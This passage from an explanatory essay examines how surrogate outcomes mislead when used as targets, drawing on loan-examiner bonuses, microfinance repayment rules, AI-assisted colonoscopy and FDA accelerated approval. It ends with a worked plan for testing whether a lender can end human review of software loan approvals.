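A target can also shift effort towards the work it measures. In the earlier example of 10,000 loans, catching invented incomes prevented more early defaults than making people build up savings, but fewer defaults overall. A reviewer who has time for only one of these checks and earns a bonus for avoiding early defaults will phone employers to check incomes and stop asking about savings. Economists call this a multitasking problem, after a 1991 model by Holmstrom and Milgrom of employees whose pay depends on only part of their job.

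People can also change how they record the surrogate. In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2012) paid loan officers under different schemes to assess real applications from the files of a large Indian bank. The officers made more than 14,000 decisions. When they earned a bonus for each approval, they rated the same applications as less risky, by as much as 0.3 standard deviations, than when their pay depended on whether the loans performed. The ratings themselves had no effect on pay. Officers gave better marks for the borrower's character and also for more objective criteria, such as the ability to cover interest payments.

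A bank that judged its lending by these ratings could mistake its worse loans for its safer ones. Cole and colleagues think the officers persuaded themselves that the loans were good, because it is uncomfortable to approve a loan one believes to be bad. They also cite a study of deliberate manipulation, in which officers at a large European bank who were paid by volume altered the information on applicants close to the minimum for approval.

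Finally, a target can harm a group for whom the surrogate predicts the final outcome poorly. Technical violations predicted arrest much less accurately for black probationers in North Carolina than for others, so an officer rewarded for acting on violations would have sent more black people to prison needlessly. The best evidence on this kind of harm comes from lending.

### Loan examiners at a British lender

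*Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, 2021) studied a British company that makes small, expensive loans to people with poor credit. The average first loan was about £290, lasted five and a half months and carried an annual interest rate of 663%. Borrowers defaulted on 35% of these loans. The company still made an average of £267 per borrower, mostly because customers in good standing could top up their loan after a month and often borrowed again. Repayment of the first loan explained only about a quarter of the variation in long-run profit.

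The company paid its loan examiners a salary plus a bonus that rose with the number of loans they issued and fell with the number that defaulted within the first few months. Long-run profit did not affect their pay. In the working-paper version, Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues (2018) explain that the company thought it infeasible to wait one or two years to judge an examiner. This is understandable, since 62% of examiners left within six months.

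These examiners decided on applications themselves instead of reviewing software's decisions, but a reviewer with the same bonus would have the same reason to refuse people. The examiners could approve or refuse a loan but could not set its size, interest rate or repayment schedule, which makes the effect of their judgement easier to isolate.

#### A stricter threshold without prejudice

Dobbie and colleagues describe the link between the two outcomes with a simple equation:

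short-run outcome = β × long-run profit + noise

The short-run outcome is better when the borrower doesn't default early. The factor β measures how much of a borrower's long-run value appears in that outcome, and it can differ between groups. Someone with an irregular income may miss payments on a first loan but remain a profitable customer for years, so β is low for a group with many such people.

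Let b be the examiner's bonus per unit of the short-run outcome, and t the cost to the examiner of approving a loan, such as a reputation for being soft. The examiner approves an applicant if

b × β × expected long-run profit ≥ t

Dividing by b × β gives the threshold in terms of what the company cares about:

expected long-run profit ≥ t / (b × β)

Suppose t / b is £60. If β is 0.6 for native-born applicants, the examiner approves those with an expected long-run profit of at least £100. If β is 0.3 for immigrants, the threshold for them is £200. The examiner therefore refuses an immigrant who would earn the company £150 but approves a native-born applicant who would earn it the same. The examiner in this model has no dislike of immigrants and predicts everyone's profits correctly.

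The bonus measure does not show this difference. The last native-born applicant to get a loan has an expected short-run outcome of £60 (0.6 × £100), and so does the last immigrant (0.3 × £200). A manager who compared the two groups on short-run results would see equal treatment. If β were 0.3 for both groups, examiners would turn away too many good customers, but equally from each group.

Competition will not eliminate bias if rival lenders pay their examiners in the same way, because they will refuse the same people. Economists often expect competition to eliminate bias, since a rival can profit by lending to people a biased company refuses. But the bias against immigrants was similar in London, where subprime lenders compete heavily, and in smaller cities with potentially less competition, which is consistent with rivals paying their examiners in the same way.

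#### What the comparison found

The data cover 45,507 first-time applicants and 254 examiners between 2012 and 2014. Branches assigned applicants by blind rotation and matched immigrants with examiners from the same background, so strict and lenient examiners can be compared, as with the bail judges. Marginal applicants are those whom a lenient examiner would approve and a strict one would refuse. If examiners apply the same profit threshold to everyone, these applicants should be equally profitable across groups.

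The table shows the differences between marginal applicants, with rough 95% confidence intervals calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| Comparison | Long-run profit | Default on the first loan |
|---|---|---|
| Immigrant vs native-born | £570 more (£230 to £910 more) | 2.5 points lower (25 lower to 20 higher) |
| Older vs younger | £348 more (£28 to £668 more) | 14.4 points lower (35 lower to 6 higher) |
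| Women vs men | £10 less (£262 less to £241 more) | 8.3 points lower (32 lower to 15 higher) |

A marginal immigrant applicant was nearly four times as profitable for the company as a marginal native-born applicant, who earned it £197. Comparing all borrowers would have hidden most of this difference, because the average immigrant was only £102 more profitable than the average native-born borrower.

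The short-run measure showed no significant bias, as the model predicts, but the intervals are so wide that this supports the model less than it might seem. The estimate is close to zero for immigrants but 14 points for older applicants, which is a large gap if it is real. It would mean that examiners were too strict with older people even by the standard of their own bonus, which the model alone couldn't explain.

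Other evidence fits the model better. The second most lenient group of examiners refused 8.5 percentage points more applicants than the most lenient group. Their default rate, the surrogate, was 2.3 points lower, but long-run profit, the final outcome, was also lower, by £29 per applicant. Refusing more people would usually reduce profit because the average loan was profitable, but profit was lower than if these examiners had picked the extra refusals at random.

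Examiners seem to have learned with experience to do what the bonus rewarded. Longer-serving examiners were slightly better than newer ones at ranking applicants by their risk of early default, but relatively worse at ranking them by long-run profit.

Dobbie and colleagues also checked whether the two outcomes diverged for the groups that lost out. Among applicants with the same predicted risk of default, predicted profit was £38 higher for immigrants than for native-born applicants, £24 higher for older people than for younger ones, and about the same for men and women. The model requires this pattern, though £38 is much less than £570. Immigrants and older applicants may have had less cash to fall back on, but the researchers lacked the data on income and spending to test this.

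#### Training on long-run profit instead

The researchers then trained an algorithm to predict long-run profit. If it had made the marginal decisions, the company would have earned about £163 more per applicant, an increase of 61%. Across all applicants, the gain would have been £55 per applicant, or 21%. The researchers found no sign that the algorithm was biased by nationality, age or sex.

With the same 8.5-point increase in refusals as the stricter examiners, the algorithm could have raised profit by £38 per applicant using all the data, and by £33 without nationality, age or sex. A better target therefore achieved most of the improvement without treating immigrants separately, which matters because the law prevents a lender from correcting the problem with a separate bonus or threshold for them.

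The 61% figure is probably too high. To calculate it, the researchers had to estimate profits for people who never took a loan. They assumed that the algorithm predicted those profits perfectly and that examiners had refused people only for reasons recorded in the data. If examiners sometimes noticed a real warning sign during the interview, the algorithm would have lent to some people whom they rightly refused.

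Nobody changed the examiners' bonus at random, so although their decisions fit the bonus, the study doesn't show that a different bonus would have removed the gap. Prejudice seems an unlikely explanation here, because immigrants usually met examiners from their own background and the examiners tended to be older themselves. It may matter more at lenders without such matching. The gap could also be much larger or smaller in other credit markets.

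The design can't show whether the refused applicants lost anything. Someone who would have kept borrowing at more than 600% interest was valuable to the lender, but may have been better off with a refusal. Long-run profit is the final outcome for the company, but it's another surrogate, and possibly a bad one, for a regulator who wants to protect borrowers.

### Early repayment in Kolkata

A lender can also build a surrogate into the loan. Microfinance lenders, which make small loans to poor people, usually demand the first repayment within weeks. This keeps default low, and the industry has long cited its high repayment rates as a success. In *Does the Classic Microfinance Model Discourage Entrepreneurship Among the Poor?* (2013), Field, Pande and colleagues tested how the rule affects borrowers' businesses.

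They worked with a lender in Kolkata and 845 women in 169 groups, who each borrowed about $90 to $225. Half of the groups, chosen at random, started repaying after two weeks, as usual. The others had a two-month grace period and then repaid on the same fortnightly schedule.

| | Usual contract | Grace period |
|---|---|---|
| Not fully repaid 24 weeks after the due date | 2% | 9% |
| Started a new business around the time of the loan | 2.0% | 4.7% |
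| Weekly business profit after nearly three years | Rs 1,579 | Rs 2,224 |

Nearly three years later, the women who had the grace period had businesses that were 41% more profitable and household incomes that were 19.5% higher, even though the grace period was a failure when judged by loan default. Much of the gain in profit came from a minority of very successful businesses, so its estimated size depends on how one treats extreme values. The estimate is 57% with no adjustment and about 29% without the most extreme cases.

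The grace period worked by letting borrowers put the whole loan into their business. Under the usual contract, they had to keep some money back for the first payments. One family ran a tailoring business with only a borrowed sewing machine. With the grace-period loan, they bought their own machine and enough cloth to start selling ready-made clothes. They repaid the loan 24 weeks late, so an evaluator looking at defaults would have counted it as a mistake.

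Among the women with a grace period, those who defaulted still had 14.6% lower profits after three years than those who repaid. As with tumour response, the surrogate was associated with the final outcome among individuals, even though it was a poor guide to the policy's effect.

The lender had good reason to keep its usual contract, because the extra profits went to the borrowers while the lender bore the defaults. Field and colleagues estimate that it would have had to charge 37% interest on a loan with a grace period, compared with 17.5% on the usual one, to break even when existing clients could choose between them. Even at that rate, it would lose money if the offer attracted riskier new customers or made borrowers a little less careful. Default was a fair measure of success for the lender, but a poor one for anyone who supported microfinance to help poor people build businesses.

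### AI-assisted colonoscopy

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes polyps, small growths on its lining. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with low rates are more likely to develop bowel cancer later, so professional bodies have spent years training doctors to raise their rates.

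Software can now raise the rate directly by marking possible polyps on the screen during the examination. The doctor reviews each mark and decides what to remove. *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance*, a 2025 statement by the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ESGE), draws on 44 randomised trials with more than 30,000 patients.

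| Share of patients with at least one | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Adenoma | 44.7% | 36.7% |
| Advanced growth | 12.7% | 11.5% |
| Polyp that can't be an early cancer (non-neoplastic) | 34.0% | 28.8% |

Most of the additional adenomas are small. ESGE considers it uncertain whether AI helps doctors find more adenomas of at least 10 millimetres, which are the most likely to become cancer. The result for advanced growths is more encouraging, with a pooled relative increase of 16% compared with 21% for all adenomas, but the true increase could be as low as 2%.

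None of the 44 trials measured how many patients later developed or died of bowel cancer. Researchers therefore simulated 100,000 people in their sixties over ten years. For every 10,000 people, AI reduced cancers from 82 to 71 and cancer deaths from 15 to 13. It also put 635 more people under surveillance with repeat colonoscopies, or about 58 for each cancer prevented.

The simulation took the link between detection rates and cancer from observations of doctors and their patients. Goodhart's law could apply here. A doctor who reaches a 45% detection rate without help may be careful in ways that also reveal large, flat growths that are easy to miss. If software raises another doctor's rate to 45% by pointing out tiny polyps, that doctor may prevent fewer cancers, and the simulation would then overstate the benefit. It may also miss some benefit, because small adenomas can take more than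 ten years to become cancer.

In March 2025, three expert panels published different conclusions from this evidence. The American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation for or against AI. AGA (2025) accepted that AI raised adenoma detection by 8 percentage points, but rated the certainty of the evidence on critical outcomes as very low. The *BMJ*, which had collaborated with the association on the evidence review, recommended against AI, according to The Hospitalist (2025). The European panel voted 13 to 6 for a weak recommendation in favour.

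The panels differed mainly over how to value a small, uncertain benefit. The European majority thought that most people who had already decided to have a colonoscopy would accept more check-ups for a slightly lower risk of cancer. The minority thought the benefit too small to justify the extra surveillance and overdiagnosis. In Becker's ASC's *AI shows promise in colonoscopy, but uncertainty remains*, Benjamin Lebwohl, who helped write the American guideline, said the panel was confident that AI would lead to more polyp removals and colonoscopies, but less sure how far it would reduce cancer.

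Some specialists trust the surrogate more. *Computer-Aided Detection in Colonoscopy* (2026) calls the evidence for AI generally very strong and treats adenoma detection as an important marker of long-term outcomes. It also says that raising the detection rate can further lower patients' cancer risk even when their doctors already meet quality standards. That may be right, since nobody has shown that the link between detection and cancer fails when software raises the rate. The trials so far can't settle the question because they measured detection, not later cancers.

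The detection rate is also a flawed target for doctors because it counts a patient once, however many adenomas the doctor finds. A doctor who cared only about the rate could search less carefully after finding the first. Counting adenomas per examination gives doctors a reason to keep looking. AI still helped by this measure, raising the average from 0.65 to 0.87. However, the measure counts a tiny adenoma as much as a large one.

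### Why some surrogates survive as targets

Rewarding people for the final outcome avoids many of these problems, but it is often impractical because the outcome takes too long to appear. No hospital could wait long enough to pay a radiologist according to how many deaths she prevents. Most of the British examiners would have left before anyone knew how profitable their customers were.

Even a short delay weakens an incentive. The researchers in the Indian experiment measured effort partly by charging some officers a small fee for each extra section of a loan file they wanted to read. When officers received their performance pay three months later instead of immediately, such measures of effort fell by 5% to 14%, and the quality of the loans they approved fell slightly.

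Final outcomes are also noisy for individual reviewers. A typical examiner at a British branch handled 179 first-time applications, which led to about 119 loans. With a default rate of 35%, chance alone could move an examiner's rate by almost 9 percentage points in either direction. Mortgage borrowers default much less often and much later, so one or two unlucky defaults could determine whether a mortgage reviewer gets a bonus.

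A flawed surrogate can therefore be better than no target. In the model of Dobbie and colleagues, an examiner on a fixed salary has no reason to study applications and approves everyone, which loses the lender money. The lender does better by rewarding a short-run outcome, as long as that outcome has some connection with profit.

In the Indian experiment, officers examined applications more carefully and detected more bad loans when they earned more for loans that performed and lost money on loans that defaulted. Profit per loan rose by up to 3.5% of the median loan size, compared with loans handled by officers whose pay depended only weakly on performance. Paying officers for volume reduced profit per loan by up to 5%.

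Default worked as a target in India but not at the British lender, probably mainly because it captured more of the final outcome in India. The Indian officers were choosing individual loans, and the profit on a loan depends largely on whether the borrower repays it. The British company earned most of its money from later borrowing, which didn't count towards the bonus. A surrogate is safer when nearly everything that improves it also improves the final outcome, and vice versa.

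The Indian officers also could influence the outcome only by choosing better loans. They saw only the application files, so they couldn't phone borrowers before a payment or reclassify a late one. A surrogate is more reliable when it is recorded by someone with no stake in the result, such as a pathologist who doesn't know whether software or a radiologist flagged a woman, than by someone with a stake, such as a loan officer who assesses the risk of his own loans.

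The way an organisation counts the surrogate matters too. A reviewer can avoid defaults by refusing everyone, so a sound target must also count the good borrowers she turns away. The British bonus rewarded volume, which presumably stopped examiners from refusing even more people. In screening, interval cancers are a safer target than the detection rate, but a clinic could still reduce them by shortening the time between screenings, without necessarily preventing any deaths.

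Combining several early outcomes makes a target harder to game by manipulating just one of them, but software that optimises a surrogate index will still exploit its weakest measure. If the index includes whether borrowers keep answering the lender's calls, an automatic reply could make a risky loan look safe. Adding a measure can also move the target towards the wrong final outcome. For the British lender, top-ups would have been an obvious addition, since they start after a month and explained 34% of the variation in long-run profit among borrowers. Including them would have given examiners less reason to refuse profitable immigrants, but it would also have encouraged them to seek out customers who would keep borrowing at 600%.

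## How should an early result be used while the final outcome is awaited?

Drug regulators have acted on early results for decades. In 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) introduced accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious condition once a trial shows an effect on a surrogate, such as tumour shrinkage. The surrogate must be "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit to patients. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to test whether the benefit exists. If it does, the FDA grants regular approval, and if it doesn't, the FDA can withdraw the drug. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) traces the idea to the HIV epidemic, when strict trial standards delayed access to new treatments.

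### How often the early result held up

Most accelerated approvals are for cancer drugs. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, looked at approvals more than five years old. Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, studied a larger, partly overlapping group. Both studies count each use of a drug as a separate approval.

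| | Liu and colleagues | Naci and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals studied | 46, from 2013 to 2017 | 90, from 2012 to 2020 |
| Benefit counted | Longer survival or better quality of life | Longer survival |
| Benefit shown | 20 (43%) | 27 (30%) |
| No benefit shown | 19 (41%) | 30 (33%) |
| Not known | 7 (15%) | 33 (37%) |

Some of the drugs in the "no benefit" row may still work. In some trials, patients in the control group switch to the new drug when their cancer progresses, which hides part of any gain in survival. But regular approval doesn't prove that a drug extends life. Liu and colleagues found that only 19 of 48 regular approvals relied on longer survival. Another 21 relied on progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies, which is also a surrogate for living longer.

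Confirmatory trials often run late. A US inspector general found in 2022 that 35 of the 104 drugs with unfinished trials had missed their original completion date, according to Kaltenboeck and colleagues. Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025) found in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* that drugs shown to extend survival won regular approval after a median of 2.2 years, compared with 3.7 years for the others. They advise doctors and patients to treat a late trial as a warning sign.

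A surrogate for benefit can also miss harm. In 2008 the FDA granted accelerated approval to Avastin for advanced breast cancer because it delayed progression. Four later trials failed to confirm a benefit, partly because more patients died from the treatment itself. The manufacturer appealed, and withdrawing the approval took 11 months. A similar dispute over Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, took 30 months.

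Congress tightened the accelerated approval rules in December 2022. The FDA may now require a drug's confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves the drug (FDA, *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway*, 2025). It can also set enrolment targets and a completion date (FDA Law Blog, *When is a confirmatory trial underway or conducted with due diligence enough*, 2025). Companies must report progress every 180 days instead of once a year, and the FDA can withdraw a drug more quickly. The first contested withdrawal under the new powers, of the cancer drug Pepaxto, took seven months.

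Starting the confirmatory trial early matters because patients are less willing to join once they can get the drug from their doctor. Tibau and colleagues found that regular approval took a median of 2.8 years if the trial was already running at the time of accelerated approval, and 5.6 years if it wasn't. An organisation that removes human review from all its decisions has a similar problem, because it no longer has reviewed cases to compare with the unreviewed ones.

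### What a report on a surrogate should disclose

Medical journals use a checklist called CONSORT for reports of randomised trials. In *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024) added 11 items to it for trials whose main outcome is a surrogate. A companion checklist, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, covers the plans researchers write before a trial begins.

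CONSORT-Surrogate requires the abstract of a trial report to state that the main outcome is a surrogate and name the final outcome it replaces. The report must explain why the researchers didn't use the final outcome, and give the evidence that supports the surrogate for that treatment, disease and population or state that there is none. It must discuss whether the trial was large and long enough to detect harm, and describe any plans to check the result against the final outcome.

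Manyara and colleagues use two trials to illustrate poor and good evidence for a surrogate. One trial used a hormone level because patients with high levels die more often, which is only an individual-level association. The other used blood pressure, for which 123 drug trials with 613,815 participants had linked larger reductions to fewer heart attacks, strokes and deaths. But this second trial tested a procedure on the nerves of the kidneys rather than a drug, so Manyara and colleagues say the link still needs checking for that procedure.

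Many trial reports have left out this information. In a review of trials from 2005 and 2006, only 37 of the 109 reports with a surrogate as the main outcome discussed whether it was valid. Manyara and colleagues couldn't find a good example of a report saying that participants had been told about the surrogate, so they adapted one from a protocol. However, a trial with a poor surrogate can satisfy every item on the checklist by admitting that the surrogate is poor.

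### A plan for an automated decision system

An organisation can combine these rules in a written plan before it changes how it makes decisions. Suppose a lender's software approves three-year car loans, and reviewers check every approval. The lender wants to know whether it can end the reviews.

| Part of the plan | The lender's entry |
|---|---|
| Final outcome | Default within three years |
| Surrogate | 60 days behind within the first six months |
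| Evidence for the surrogate | Past comparisons of lending with and without review, followed for three years |
| Comparison | 10,000 approvals with review and 10,000 without, assigned at random |
| Result that would keep review | At least 84 more defaults without review |
| Follow-up | If review ends, reviewers still check a random tenth of approvals |
| Further checks | Separate results for salaried and self-employed borrowers, and a new check after each software update |
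| Pay | No bonus depends on early defaults |

The evidence should come from comparisons of lending policies. Old records showing that early defaulters often cause losses aren't enough, for the same reason as with the hormone. If the lender has no such comparisons, it should say so in the plan and give the surrogate less weight.

The threshold of 84 comes from the lender's costs. Say reviewers block 500 of every 10,000 approvals, and a default costs five times as much as turning away a good borrower. If review prevents P errors, it introduces 500 − P, and it breaks even when

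5 × P = 500 − P

so P is about 83. With random assignment, P is simply the number of extra defaults in the group without review.

This calculation also shows whether the comparison is large enough. If about one loan in ten defaults, chance alone could move the difference by about 80 in either direction, so a result of 120 extra defaults wouldn't show whether the true difference is above the threshold. With four times as many loans, this margin would be half as large relative to the threshold. Results for separate groups are even less certain. If half of the borrowers are self-employed, their threshold is 42 extra defaults, but the margin is almost 60.

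The plan should therefore specify what happens if the result is unclear. The FDA faced this problem with Ocaliva, a liver disease drug, when confirmatory trials failed to show a benefit but a comparison with the records of untreated patients suggested one. The FDA refused regular approval in 2024 but left the drug on the market while it considered more data. In 2025 it found further safety problems and asked the company to withdraw the drug. The lender could avoid a similar delay by agreeing in advance that review continues until the result is clear.

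A threshold is useful only if someone enforces it. Key FDA staff thought Exondys 51, a drug for a muscle-wasting disease, would need to raise a missing protein to at least 10% of its normal level to be reasonably likely to help patients. In trials the level stayed below 1%, but the FDA still granted the drug accelerated approval in 2016. According to Kaltenboeck and colleagues, the company then missed its deadline for confirmatory data and was still selling the drug in 2026. A lender could make someone who doesn't run the software project responsible for enforcing its threshold.

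The lender can't wait three years after every software update, but it can run the old and new versions on the same past applications. Researchers did this with two versions of Transpara, using the same past cases for both. If both versions approve a loan, the lender can use its known outcome to judge the new version. It needs new follow-up mainly for applicants whom only the new version would approve.

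Evidence from one population may not hold in another. BioSpace's *Summit's ivonescimab optimism meets FDA scrutiny* describes a lung cancer drug that the FDA declined to approve, partly because 93% of the cases of progression or death in its trial were in patients enrolled in China. The agency couldn't tell whether the gain in progression-free survival would also occur in American patients.

Keeping early default out of the bonus scheme protects its reliability as a measure. If the lender wants to pay for performance, it can base bonuses on another outcome, such as arrears after a year, and keep early default for the evaluation.

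### Matching the evidence to the decision

After six months the lender will know only the early defaults. Suppose that, as in an earlier example, early default occurs among 30% of eventual defaulters and 2% of good borrowers. If review prevents 84 errors and introduces 416, the group without review should have about 34 more early defaults (0.30 × 84 + 0.02 × 416), but chance could move that difference by almost 60 either way. So even if the two groups have the same number of early defaults after six months, review may still be worth keeping.

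A large difference would be much more informative. If the group without review had 100 more early defaults, even the low end of the range, about 40, would imply that review prevents more than 100 errors. The lender could then restore review for everyone without waiting the remaining two and a half years. A surrogate can therefore justify stopping a harmful change even if it is too weak to show that the change is safe. This calculation assumes that the 30% and 2% still apply to the loans that reviewers would block.

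The MASAI screening trial treated low detection in its early results as a possible reason to stop and used interval cancers to test safety. NHS-Galleri planned to report cancer stage first and deaths later. The FDA similarly distinguishes harm from benefit. According to BioSpace's *Ivonescimab's changing fortunes and the future of NSCLC trial design*, the agency's 2025 draft guidance recommends checking survival for signs of harm even when a trial's main outcome is something else, but doesn't always require proof that patients live longer.

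A bad early result can mislead too. In Kolkata, giving borrowers a grace period raised defaults but made their businesses more profitable. An organisation that stops a system early should therefore keep following the people the system has already affected. A promising or unclear surrogate is usually a good reason to extend a trial, since the comparison continues and little is lost if the surrogate is wrong.

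Britain is taking a gradual approach to AI in breast screening. The UK National Screening Committee (2023) invited researchers to lead a prospective evaluation. In 2026 the GEMINI study tested 17 ways of adding AI to the usual process and found that AI could increase cancer detection without recalling more women. The committee does not recommend AI for the national programme, according to Times Higher Education's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent*. SelectScience's article of the same title says the findings address several evidence gaps the committee had identified and support EDITH, a larger trial at sites across the UK.

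### Does waiting cost too much?

Critics object that it's unfair to stop a system on weak evidence but demand strong evidence before relying on it, because people lose the benefits in the meantime. In a recent example, the FDA twice refused accelerated approval for the melanoma drug RP1, although tumours shrank or disappeared in a third of the 140 patients in its trial. In CBS News' *FDA blocked melanoma drug as confusion reigned under Makary*, the oncologist Eric Whitman estimated that the drug could save up to 2,500 patients a year if it worked as well as in the trial. The company had ignored repeated FDA advice to change the trial's design. RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reports that the FDA approved the drug in August 2026, after an advisory committee overwhelmingly recommended it.

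Whitman's estimate is close to a third of the 8,500 Americans expected to die of melanoma this year, so it seems to count a tumour response as a life saved. The colorectal cancer trials show how risky that can be. Still, early access has clearly saved some lives. Naci and colleagues estimate that older Americans gained 76,164 years of life from early access to cancer drugs between 2012 and 2022. *Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (To, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that patients on most of the drugs studied did better than patients on existing treatments. But three of the four researchers work for Genentech, which sold Avastin, and patients weren't randomly assigned to the drugs.

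Three approvals accounted for 68% of the years gained, while 41 of the 90 brought no gain and four seem to have shortened lives. The FDA can also take longer to reach a final decision on drugs that don't work. Three of the six breast cancer approvals led to longer survival, and the final decision on those took an average of 16.3 months, compared with 36.4 months for approvals without a survival benefit. If each drug had the same number of new patients a month, 2.2 times as many patients would have received a drug that didn't extend life as one that did before the final decision (36.4 / 16.3). Early approval would then be worthwhile only if the average benefit of a drug that works is more than 2.2 times the average harm of one that doesn't.

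The benefit may well be that large for a patient with no other treatment. But most automated decisions have an alternative, which is to keep the reviewers. If they do a reasonable job, waiting takes some staff time and allows a few avoidable errors, whereas removing the reviewers too early could let many more errors through.

I think the objection is right about places where human review does harm. In one large American city, bail judges made more errors than the algorithm would have made alone. A rule that requires strong evidence only from those who want to remove review would keep such judges in charge indefinitely, so human review should face the same test as the software. Random assignment, where it is acceptable, also limits the harm done while waiting. In the lender's comparison, half of the applicants get the software's decision without review from the first day. If the reviewers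 are doing more harm than good, those applicants avoid that harm while the lender collects evidence.
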